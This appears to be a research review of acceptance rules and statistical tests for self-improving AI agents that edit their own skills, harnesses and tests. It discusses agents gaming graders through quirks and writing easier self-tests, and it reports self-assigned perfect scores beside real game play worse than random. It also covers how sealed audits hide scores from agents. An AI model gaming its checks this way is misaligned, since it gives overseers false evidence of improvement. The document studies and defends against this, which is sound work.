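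AHE and HyperAgents, which focus on engineering the harness, improved test results in seven of eight cases. GEPA and A-Evolve, which turn reflections on past runs into reusable changes, did so in only three of eight. With Codex, where they could change prompts, skills and settings but not the harness's source code, GEPA and A-Evolve got worse on both benchmarks. The Codex result is more relevant to agents that edit only text. AHE's best versions for Terminal-Bench came from rounds 18 and 20, so the budget of five rounds in the other study may have been too small for it.

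All 16 agents also stopped solving some tasks that the original agent had solved. One agent's average success rose by 5.2 points, but it never solved ten tasks that the original had solved at least once in eight attempts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that improving the harness can help little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve, and many of the remaining failures may come from the model. They therefore tried long games, where an agent has more to learn about its surroundings. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent must discover the rules by playing, harness scaling raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, a gain of about 80% for each. On five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the gain was about 11%.

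These are large improvements over sequential refinement with the same budget. Part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from tools the agents wrote for themselves, such as one for comparing successive screens. But each agent adapted its harness to one game and was then scored on that game. The result is good evidence that agents can adapt to an unfamiliar environment, but we can't conclude from it whether an accepted change will work elsewhere.

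### Shifted tasks and lost abilities

In EvoPathBench, an agent learns to trade in a simulated market and saves its lessons in a skill or a memory. For *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,800 streams of five learning episodes each. After every episode, the agent may update its saved text, and the researchers test a frozen copy on held-out episodes to track how a single ability develops. They score the agent by its return minus penalties for breaking trading limits, and compare it with an agent that never updates anything.

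Some held-out episodes resemble the learning episodes but have new price movements. Others also change the format in which the agent sees the market or replace its opponents. Five methods for evolving skills gained or lost the following amounts:

| Method | Similar tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.822 | +0.293 |
| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 |
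| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 |
| SkillX | +0.252 | −0.091 |

Every method did worse on shifted tasks than on similar ones, and three of the five fell below the agent that learned nothing. SkillBoost, which did best, comes from the same researchers as the benchmark.

Noise makes the smaller numbers hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues also tested each agent with its skill switched off, which should make it equivalent to the agent that never learns. In this test, SkillOpt's skill had an effect of −0.032 on held-out episodes. The table implies an average effect of about +0.25 if similar and shifted tasks are weighted equally. These two estimates of the same effect differ by about as much as SkillOpt lost on shifted tasks, so that loss is weak evidence that the skill does harm. SkillBoost's skill had an effect of +1.238 in the same test, which supports its gains.

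Other streams tested whether agents keep what they have learned. The agent had two episodes of one kind, then three of other kinds, and the researchers measured its performance on the first kind before and after those three. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of runs. The score of the agent that never learns fell in 23.6%, purely because results vary. But SkillOpt's losses were larger when they occurred, and an average over all runs hides the few severe ones. When its score fell, the average loss was 5.6, compared with 3.1 for the other agent, and in the worst tenth of runs the average loss was 12.7, compared with 7.5.

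In a third group of streams, the market's rule reversed, and no method adapted reliably. One SkillBoost update shows how old validation tasks can hinder adaptation. One candidate skill gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost an average of 2.9 on earlier ones. Another gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks and lost 8.9 on the new one, which gave it the best overall average. Selecting by average score alone would have accepted the second skill, although it was wrong for the changed market. SkillBoost's limit on regressions rejected both.

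Lin and colleagues then tested stricter acceptance directly by running a simple skill updater with and without safeguards that required an improvement and limited regressions. Afterwards, they scored every candidate, accepted or not, on unseen episodes.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that really helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
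| Validation agreed with held-out results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harm, mainly by letting fewer changes through. Validation predicted held-out results no better than before, but performance in this experiment still rose by 0.368 on similar tasks and 1.420 on shifted ones. Offering the updater four candidates instead of one improved the best available candidate but lowered the score on shifted tasks by 1.463. The optimiser's curse is a likely cause, given how unreliable validation was.

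### SkillOpt's own evidence of transfer

Yang and colleagues report much better results for SkillOpt. Their main scores already come from held-out tasks, and they also tested finished skills with other models and harnesses without further training. The paper compares these transferred skills only with no skill and with a skill that SkillOpt trained for the new setting, so the table adds the scores of human-written skills from the main experiments.

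| Skill moved | Benchmark | No skill | Transferred skill | Human-written skill | SkillOpt skill trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 42.9 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Maths | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.8 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Maths | 23.2 | 28.8 | 16.8 | 27.2 |
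| Codex to Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 81.8 | 37.1 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code to Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 71.1 | 50.7 | 85.0 |
| Codex to Claude Code | Maths | 40.8 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code to Codex | Maths | 35.2 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 78.4 |

Every transferred skill scored higher than using no skill. A skill trained on one set of maths problems, OlympiadBench, also raised scores on another, Omni-MATH, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for three models. But in four of the eight rows above, the human-written skill scored higher than the transferred one. The paper gives a single figure for each result, without error bars, and the smallest gain in the table, 1.6 points, amounts to about two questions.

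SkillOpt's skills transferred well here and poorly in EvoPathBench, partly because the shifts here are smaller. When a spreadsheet skill moves from Codex to Claude Code, the tools change but the tasks and the grader stay the same. For instance, SkillOpt's rule to write computed values instead of formulas raises the score in any harness that uses this grader. A gain can therefore hold up across harnesses and still come partly from a quirk of the test.

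SkillOpt also had far more evidence in its own experiments, where it normally learned from batches of 40 tasks. In EvoPathBench, it saw one trading episode at a time and could update only five times. Trading results also depend on random price movements, whereas a spreadsheet cell is either right or wrong.

The most likely explanation is that SkillOpt's biggest gains come from learning fixed conventions, such as how to format an answer or where to write a result. Such rules keep working wherever the convention applies, but there is less reason to expect a trading rule that fits a few episodes to work in the next market.

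### Repeated runs, other starting points and other models

Even a gain on new tasks may not recur if someone reruns the loop. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments with two methods that save written lessons from past tasks. The spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons, and the best and worst of three identical runs could differ by 10 points. One method, ReasoningBank, raised average success on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard. Chance could easily explain that difference. When the tasks came in random order, the agent scored 4.5 points below an agent without memory.

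Ye and colleagues read the saved lessons and found that some advised using programming interfaces, although the agent had only a browser. Better descriptions of the environment and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

Results on EvoPathBench also depended on the order of the episodes. With the same five episodes in three different orders, SkillOpt's final result was +5.6, −3.9 or +0.9. To separate this effect from luck in the final test, Lin and colleagues ran one finished SkillBoost skill 50 times on each of two episodes. It beat the agent that never learns in 43 runs on a similar episode but did worse than that agent in 48 runs on a shifted one, so the failure on the shifted episode was due to the skill.

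Searching over more candidates can make results less repeatable. In one comparison in *MAGE* (2026), using five candidates instead of three raised the average score, but it also raised the standard deviation between runs from 4.7 to 17.5 points. Only three runs used five candidates, so the 17.5 figure is rough. In the same paper, a fixed hand-written prompt solved 70% of a set of maths problems, more than any optimiser that worked by reflecting on errors.

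An agent that already performs well has less to gain from added memory or prompt changes. *ReasoningBank* reported that its memory raised an agent's score on part of WebArena from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the newer agent that Ye and colleagues used reached 55.3% on the same part without any memory. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival to GEPA, describes GEPA adding marginal rules to a prompt that was already good, which made the prompt longer while accuracy stagnated.

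Transfer to other models is also less reliable than SkillOpt's results suggest. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did very well on that model and raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%. But hand-written prompts did better than them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks and with GLM 5 on algebra. Models also differ in how well they use saved text. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) found that some agents keep substantial gains on held-out interactions while others stay close to where they started, often because they do not reuse relevant notes.

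The effect of a change also depends on the environment. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a growing collection of tools and skills. As the skill collection grew, GEPA raised the share of business workflows completed from 18.9% to 24.1%, but on a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.4%. As the tool collection grew, GEPA helped agents keep their performance on earlier tasks, but on Agents' Last Exam their performance on tasks that needed new tools fell by 28.5%, which a test of old abilities would not have detected.

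### What a robustness test should require

The first requirement is to compare instructions on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, which added about a tenth to the cost of the loop. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is accurate enough to confirm a gain of 20 points. Confirming a gain of three points takes a few hundred tasks, and a smaller test leaves such a gain unproven.

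Repeated attempts help, but less than new tasks do. Suppose the true effect of an edit varies between tasks with standard deviation σ_b, and luck in a single pair of attempts adds noise with standard deviation σ_w. With m tasks and k attempts per task for each version, the standard error of the measured gain is

√((σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / m).

If σ_b is 30 points and σ_w is 50, then 100 tasks with one attempt each give a standard error of 5.8 points. Attempting each task four times reduces it to 3.9, but spending the same 400 runs on 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.9. Repeats are still the better choice when new tasks are scarce. A team choosing between loops, rather than between two finished skills, should also repeat the whole loop several times and vary the order of the tasks.

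Shifted tasks should differ in ways the agent is likely to encounter, such as a new file layout, different customers or reworded requests. The changed market format in EvoPathBench is the closest these experiments come to rewording. Requiring an improvement on every shifted set would be too strict, since a rule about invoices cannot help with contracts, but a clear loss should block the instruction change. At least one set should also use a different grader, for example one that recalculates a spreadsheet after changing its data, because otherwise a rule that exploits the grader will pass every test. When the work itself changes, the team has to remove outdated validation tasks, or those tasks will block updates to outdated rules.

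Testing a skill on a second model matters only if the skill will run on one, which often happens because teams upgrade their models. The mixed results on transfer suggest retesting every skill after an upgrade and comparing the results with using no skill, since the new model may do as well without it.

An equal-budget baseline is a separate test of whether the loop was worth running. It compares the loop with spending the same computing budget on extra attempts with the old version, or with asking an expert to write the skill. This comparison is unnecessary for a one-line edit that costs nothing to run, but important when a change makes the agent slower or more expensive. Such changes are common. Of the 11 agents in *Beneath the Surface* whose average success rose, eight cost more per attempt than the original.

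## Experiments comparing acceptance rules

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 validation tasks with its current skill and would solve 68 with either of two proposed rewrites. With the first rewrite, it would solve the same 60 tasks plus eight more. With the second, it would solve 20 new tasks but fail 12 that it solved before. An acceptance rule based only on the average score would treat the two rewrites the same.

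A paired test can. It compares both versions on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they agree. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each remaining task with a probability of at most one half, like a coin toss. With w wins and ℓ regressions, the p-value is the chance that fair coin tosses would produce at least as many wins:

p = P(Bin(w + ℓ, ½) ≥ w),

where Bin(m, ½) is the number of heads in m tosses. The clean candidate has a p-value of 0.004. The mixed candidate has one of 0.108, so luck alone would produce such a result about one time in nine. A test that compares only the totals, 60 and 68, gives about 0.12 for both and misses how strong the evidence for the clean candidate is.

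The mixed candidate also breaks 20% of the tasks that the agent used to solve. A team might accept these regressions in return for a large gain, but it has to know about them first. Between May and September 2026, four papers proposed acceptance rules that count wins and regressions task by task.

### A hard limit on regressions

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies agents that handle electronic health records. The agent has a library of at most ten skills. After each batch of 48 training tasks, a model groups the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. The agent then tries each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half that it had failed and half that it had passed.

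The agent also repeats the probe with the incumbent, because a task it failed through bad luck may well succeed next time with any skill. F₀ is the number of previously failed tasks that the incumbent now solves, and R₀ is the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F and R are the same counts for the candidate. GRASP accepts the candidate with the largest net gain among those for which

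(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The first condition applies the simple rule about averages to the probe, and the second is the regression limit. The limit matters more here than on an ordinary validation set because failures make up half of the probe. Suppose the agent normally solves 80% of its tasks, and an edit fixes 4 of the 18 failures but breaks 3 of the 18 successes. The edit gains one task on the probe but would lower the success rate on the normal mix of tasks by about nine percentage points.

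On MedAgentBench, where an agent looks up patient data and writes medical orders, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 40.6% of held-out tasks without skills and 88.8% with GRASP. The best of five other methods reached 67.8%. Moll and colleagues also removed parts of the acceptance rule.

| Version | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full rule | 88.8% |
| Net gain required, no regression limit | 81.8% |
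| Only previously failed tasks count | 80.2% |
| Probe runs, but the skill writer picks an edit without the scores | 70.8% |
| Probe runs, but the edit is a random pick | 67.2% |
| No test, four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
| No test, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |

These results provide evidence that was missing for SkillOpt, whose developers never ran it without its acceptance rule. Most of the benefit came from having any test. Requiring a net gain raised scores by 11 to 18 points compared with making four proposals and ignoring the probe. The regression limit added another seven points, but this gain is less certain because each reduced version had only three runs and the full version's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

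When Moll and colleagues added GRASP's acceptance rule to the five rival methods, each improved by 1.6 to 15 points on familiar types of task, but their average on new types did not rise. GRASP scored 56.3% on the new types, compared with 8.7% for an agent without skills. The researchers attribute this score to GRASP's small library, in which the loop can add, change and remove skills. GRASP's gains depended on the model and the benchmark. On a second version of MedAgentBench, GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% with GRASP and 70.5% without skills.

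GRASP doesn't check whether an edit won by luck. Its accepted edits typically won by three or four tasks, and even four wins with no regressions give a p-value of 0.06. A paired test at the usual 5% level would probably have rejected at least half of them. The agent still improved greatly, most likely because it started with an empty library and many early edits were real improvements. Smith and Winkler's figures suggest that luck matters less when the options differ a lot.

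A regression limit on 18 tasks can miss harmful edits and reject harmless ones. An edit that breaks 5% of the tasks an agent can solve has a 40% chance of breaking none of those 18. If the agent fails each of the 18 tasks 10% of the time by chance, an edit that has no effect will show more failures than the incumbent in 39% of comparisons. Because the rule compares totals, it also allows an edit to break one task if another starts passing.

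An overall limit can miss damage to one kind of work, such as the monthly invoices in the earlier example, so some systems set limits for groups of tasks. According to Lin and colleagues, SkillBoost accepts a candidate only if its average is higher and its regressions stay within limits for both single cases and groups. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), the pass rate may fall by at most two percentage points in any earlier family of tasks. In a family with fewer than 50 tasks, this rules out any net loss, because one task counts for more than two points. One version of the system also uses an accepted skill only for the family it was written for, which protects the other families without testing them.

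### A significance test for every edit

*SAGE* replaces SkillOpt's acceptance rule and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. It accepts a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

1. The weighted net gain is positive: w − λℓ > 0.
2. The wins are unlikely to be luck: P(Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w) < α.
3. The candidate breaks at most a share τ of the n tasks that the incumbent solves: ℓ/n ≤ τ.

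The weight λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression. With λ = 1, the second condition is the paired test from the opening example. With λ = 2, a candidate has to win two thirds of the disagreements just to break even, so the test uses a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. The clean candidate's p-value then rises from 0.004 to 0.039. The mixed candidate fails the first condition, because 20 wins minus twice 12 regressions is negative. (The paper prints the probability as "more than w" wins, but its remark that p equals 1 when the versions never disagree holds only for "w or more".)

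The experiments covered five benchmarks and four models, for a total of 20 settings. Both rules used the same optimiser and number of proposals. SAGE's final score was higher than SkillOpt's in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.73 points. The regression rate, which is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, fell in 19 settings and stayed the same in one. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, it fell from 36.5% to zero, while the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78.

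Comparing task by task without the significance test brought 6.20 of the 8.73 points, and the test added the other 2.53. Although the test can only reject more edits, it can lead to a better skill because a damaging edit in SkillOpt also worsens the starting point for later ones.

The fall in the regression rate is weaker evidence than it looks. If the rate comes from the validation tasks, the rule lowers it by construction. Some regressions would also occur without any edit. If an agent solves every problem 60% of the time, a second run with the same skill will fail, on average, 40% of the problems solved on the first. The 36.5% rate therefore doesn't show that SkillOpt's edits made the agent lose a third of its abilities.

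The final scores are better evidence, but the paper reports no error bars, no scores from before the first edit and no values for λ, α and τ. *SAGE* also argues that the benefit grows with the risk of regressions, but its results fit this only loosely. SAGE gained 2.6 points on spreadsheets, where SkillOpt's regression rate averaged 17%, and 6.8 points on ALFWorld, where the rate averaged 6%.

The test is also hard to pass when there are few tasks. At the 5% level with λ = 1, a candidate needs at least five wins, even if it has no regressions. On a set of 18 tasks, that is a lead of 28 percentage points, so the rule would reject any smaller improvement, even a real one.

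### Testing by betting

Many candidates are clearly good or bad long before the agent has attempted every task, so stopping early could save money. But checking an ordinary test after each task and stopping once it looks favourable makes false promotions much more likely. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that allows stopping at any time.

PACE tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the candidate. Whenever the two versions disagree on a task, the gambler stakes half of the current wealth. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a regression by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler's average wealth cannot rise above one dollar. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would be higher than one dollar. PACE accepts the candidate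 as soon as the wealth reaches 20 dollars and rejects it if the tasks run out first. For a permitted error of α, the threshold is 1/α.

The clean candidate passes on its eighth win, when its wealth reaches 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. The mixed candidate ends with a wealth of 1.5²⁰ × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.81, although it could have reached 20 earlier if most of its wins had come first.

With PACE's fixed stake, the gambler's wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%, of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but PACE would reject it at least half the time even with unlimited tasks. A smaller stake, or one that adapts to the results, would help.

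ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems, with a separate language model proposing changes to their prompts. The loop reused 40 validation problems, and ZayxShawn checked the accepted changes on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could delete. Accepting every change that scored higher led to three or more changes per run, 30 to 42% of which brought no improvement. PACE accepted only the one real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well on accuracy, so the advantage of betting in this experiment was mainly that it needed fewer evaluations.

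In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied from run to run. Accepting every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 changes per run. At least 72% of these were false promotions, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

### One error budget for a whole run

PACE limits the error for each candidate to 5%. REUSE, the rule from Sun and colleagues, limits the chance of even one false promotion in a run to 5%. It does this by restricting feedback and dividing up the permitted error.

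The optimiser model has unrestricted use of separate development data, but the only information it receives from the evaluation tasks is the history of decisions to accept or reject candidates. For any one history, the next candidates do not otherwise depend on the evaluation tasks, so a paired test of them is valid. Because the history that the loop will follow is not known in advance, REUSE reserves a share of the allowed error for every comparison that could arise in any possible history.

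Suppose the loop has reached round t after p acceptances, with K candidates per round. The acceptances could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. With a total permitted error of α, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

The first two factors ensure that the shares never add up to more than α, however long the run lasts. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates, the share in round 1 is

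0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8) ≈ 0.0016.

In round 10, after two acceptances, it is

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512) ≈ 0.000000002,

or about 2 in a billion. By default, REUSE spends half of each share on the paired test and half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. A candidate without regressions then needs 11 wins in round 1 and 30 wins in round 10. In the opening example, the incumbent left only 40 tasks unsolved, so a candidate in round 10 would have to solve three quarters of them and break nothing.

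For n tasks, of which the two versions disagree on a share d, the smallest true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

√(2d ln(2/δ) / n).

If the versions disagree on 20% of 2,000 tasks, a candidate needs a gain of 3.8 points to pass in round 1 and 6.4 points in round 10. If they disagree on 20% of 100 tasks, it needs 17 points in round 1, and by round 10 no candidate can pass.

The next table shows the result of applying each rule to the two candidates from the opening example, assuming that the incumbent would solve the same 60 tasks again. The settings are λ = 1, α = 0.05 and a 10% limit on regressions for SAGE.

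| Rule | 8 wins, no regressions | 20 wins, 12 regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average | Accept | Accept |
| GRASP | Accept | Reject: 12 new regressions |
| SAGE | Accept: p = 0.004 | Reject: p = 0.108, and 20% of solved tasks broken |
| PACE | Accept: wealth reaches 25.6 | Reject, unless most wins come early |
| REUSE (round 1, two candidates) | Reject: p = 0.0039, limit 0.0031 | Reject |

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest areas by type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and measured the real effect of every accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples.

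| Rule | Changes accepted in 30 runs | False promotions | Average final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Paired test, 5% error per candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni (5% divided by 1,600 comparisons) | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE prevented all false promotions, but the program ended up no better than if the loop had picked the best score each time. Picking the best score led to 75 false promotions, but they did little lasting damage here. The worst lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later improvements made up for such losses. With REUSE, people could trust each accepted change, and the agent changed three times per run on average instead of 13.

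### Whether controlling each decision is enough

ZayxShawn argues that correcting for the whole run is unnecessary and too conservative. A version of PACE that corrected across rounds sometimes rejected the only real improvement in the experiment. However, ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE's 5% applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, and that the theory does not cover loops that write new candidates after seeing earlier results on the same tasks.

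Sun and colleagues consider that omission the central problem. Once earlier results on the evaluation tasks have influenced a candidate, even the 5% for that single candidate is no longer guaranteed.

Sun and colleagues are right on the theoretical point that limiting the error of each decision does not limit the error of a whole run. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) measures this effect for agents that search for trading strategies. The agent proposed about ten strategies in each of 3,000 research programmes where there was no real gain to find. A sequential test with a 5% error for each strategy accepted at least one useless strategy in 18.4% of programmes. Sharing a single error budget among the strategies reduced this to 1.77%. Because only new data counted as evidence, these errors came from repeated testing, not from adaptation to the test data.

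The experiment with the forest data is more favorable to ZayxShawn's position. The paired test with a 5% error per candidate made only four false promotions in 30 runs of 200 rounds. With 10,000 evaluation examples, it made three and finished at 7.23 points, slightly above REUSE's 7.19. One reason is that the chance of false promotion is near 5% only for a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent. Most useless changes are clearly worse and have almost no chance of being promoted. However, the experiment did not test PACE itself, because Sun and colleagues used an ordinary paired test instead of the betting procedure.

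The Bonferroni rule ignores adaptation and also made no false promotions, so the experiment does not prove that adaptation did any harm that a simpler correction would not have prevented.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a middle position. Its rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. TRUST gathers evidence by betting, as PACE does, and corrects for reused tasks. Each acceptance also loosens the next test somewhat, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two.

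In experiments on question answering and programming, agents edited their own harnesses. When any change that raised the score was accepted, 45.59% of accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. TRUST also had the largest final gain of the rules compared, averaging 24.84 points. These results are the best evidence so far that control over a whole run can be practical for agents.

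TRUST also has weaknesses. With a tolerance of two points, ten accepted changes that each lower performance by 1.9 points would reduce it by 19 points in total, and none of them would count as an error. The correction for reused tasks also depends on a limit that the designers choose for how much reuse can inflate a score, which they cannot check directly.

How strict an acceptance rule should be depends on how much damage a single bad change can do. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) explains that an earlier system, the Statistical Gödel Machine, guards against even one false acceptance in a run because it treats accepted edits as irreversible. A skill file is easy to restore, so for an agent that drafts reports, it is probably enough to limit the risk of a false acceptance at each decision and occasionally check the agent on fresh tasks. An agent that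 makes payments or deletes records can do permanent damage before anyone restores the file, which is a good reason to use the stricter guarantee.

### What strictness costs

With 2,000 examples, the Bonferroni rule accepted 1.3 changes per run and improved the program by only 2.35 points. It required a p-value below 0.00003 for every comparison, regardless of earlier results. With 10,000 examples, the improvement reached 6.90 points, so the rule's strictness had limited the gains mainly because there was too little data.

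REUSE avoided this problem more through screening than through its formula. The loop first compared candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the evaluation set. In ten further runs, about four candidates per run reached that set. If only one candidate at a time reaches the test, K is 1 and t counts only the tests. The fourth test after two acceptances then has an error share of 7 in 100,000 rather than 2 in a billion. When Sun and colleagues tested a candidate in every round, REUSE accepted one change per run, fewer than Bonferroni did.

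Teams can copy this approach by discarding weak candidates with plentiful tasks that take little compute, and keeping unused tasks for the few candidates that remain. But few teams have thousands of graded tasks for an agent, and an agent's attempt at a task takes far more compute than a classifier's prediction. Even GRASP's 36-task probe used 411 of the 534 model calls in each training batch. Sengupta left the test for harness edits out of the live software engineering experiments because it took too long.

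Strict rules also reject some improvements. ZayxShawn gave one agent a milder flaw, and removing it could raise the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points, while accepting every change that scored higher gained all 18 but also let in some harmful changes. In EvoPathBench, safeguards that halved harmful updates also lost about one in six improvements.

Some useful edits are lost because most rules accept or reject a revision as a whole. *EVISKILL* (2026) reports that selected edits from a rejected revision can still raise an agent's success on its training tasks. Testing each edit separately could save the useful ones, but it would require more comparisons and therefore stronger evidence for each. ZayxShawn advises against PACE where the expected gains are tiny and missing one would be worse than accepting a useless change.

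### What the rules leave untested

REUSE has the strongest guarantee of the four rules, but its evidence is the least relevant to agent skills. Sun and colleagues tested it on a classification program whose settings came from a fixed menu. The program's predictions did not vary between runs, and the test had thousands of examples with clear right answers. They name agents that write code as a next step. An agent's skill can change behaviour in many more ways than those settings could, and the agent may fail at a task it solved on an earlier run. GRASP and SAGE have results on real agent skills but no guarantee for a whole run, and PACE has results only for short prompts and small models. None of the four papers compares its rule with all three others.

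SAGE and PACE, as tested, also need a grader that either passes or fails each task. With partial credit, a count of wins would not reflect how large each win or loss is.

Under all of these rules, the goal is a higher score. SkillOpt's instruction to write computed values instead of formulas would probably pass every one of them, because it does raise the score. Better statistics only make it more certain that the score will rise. ZayxShawn writes that the test cannot certify improvements that the validation set "cannot see", and it also cannot detect damage that the validation set doesn't measure.

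## Experiments on agents that write their own tests

The acceptance rules described so far rely on tests that the agent cannot change. Many teams do not have such tests, for example when an agent works on a new business process and nobody has written a grader for its tasks. These teams may be tempted to let the agent write its own tests along with its skills, which gives the agent control over both the skills and the evidence used to judge them.

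This can go wrong without any attempt to cheat. If an agent wrongly assumes that every invoice is in euros, it will build that assumption into both the skill and the tests, and the skill will pass them all. The agent can also drift towards writing easier tests, because they raise the pass rate just as a better skill does. A stricter statistical test does not help with either problem.

### High marks for bad players

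*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with five Atari games. The agent wrote a program, called a policy, that chose the moves, and a file of tests that scored the policy from 0 to 1. Each run started with a weak policy and a first set of tests, and the agent could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers then scored the final policy on 30 complete games that the agent had never seen. These games had slightly altered controls, which sometimes repeated the previous move, for example.

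When nothing blocked bad rewrites, GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in all five games, but its real scores were poor.

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's policy | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 272 | 1,669 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 0 | 42,055 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 879 | 6,952 |

A score of −21 in Pong means the policy lost every point. Across seven models and five games, every self-assigned score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 policies did worse than random play.

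A score of 1.00 means only that the policy passed all of the agent's own tests, which may not have required human-level play. Useless policies scored about as high on these tests as useful ones. On Breakout, Qwen3.6-Plus wrote a policy that scored 0.92 on the agent's tests but earned no points in the game, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one that scored 0.94 and earned 9.0. Part of the gap between test scores and game scores may come from the altered controls, which the agents could not have known about. But in real deployments, too, users do things that an agent's tests did not anticipate.

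Some agents never found a good policy, and others found one and then overwrote it, which is worse for a system meant to accumulate skill. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek's policy reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout. Weaker models tended to overwrite strategies that worked, while stronger models were more stable but still misjudged how well their policies would do.

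### A sealed audit, step by step

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide what to accept. That decision belongs to a sealed audit, a test that the agent can neither write nor see. The audit is an ordinary scoring program, not a person or another language model. Its tasks differ from those the agent practises on and from those the researchers use for the final score. A round has six steps:

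1. The agent submits a candidate policy together with candidate tests. The harness rejects them if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The harness runs both the incumbent and the candidate on the hidden tasks, if necessary several times, and averages the results. The incumbent's score is b and the candidate's is c.
3. It sets a tolerance δ, which is either a fixed minimum or a percentage of b, whichever is larger.
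4. It accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ.
5. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject". The tasks, the scores and the tolerance stay hidden.
6. After a rejection, it restores both the old policy and the old tests.

The rollback includes the tests because tests that suit a rejected policy would otherwise steer the next proposals in the same wrong direction. Limiting feedback to a single bit, as REUSE also does, makes it hard for the agent to tailor its policy to the audit.

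SEAL is more lenient than SkillOpt, which rejects even a tie. SEAL's tolerance keeps noise from causing the audit to block harmless rewrites, but small losses can add up, as they can under TRUST. A team could prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version so far. SEAL also lacks REUSE's correction for repeated use of the same tasks.

### Sealed audits against the alternatives

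To find out which parts of SEAL matter, the researchers compared six conditions on Breakout:

- No protection: every rewrite takes effect.
- Stricter tests: the agent may change its tests only to make them stricter.
- Baseline check: the candidate must beat a trivial policy in a check that the agent writes.
- Own tests with rollback: the agent's tests decide, and a rejection restores the old policy and tests.
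- SEAL.
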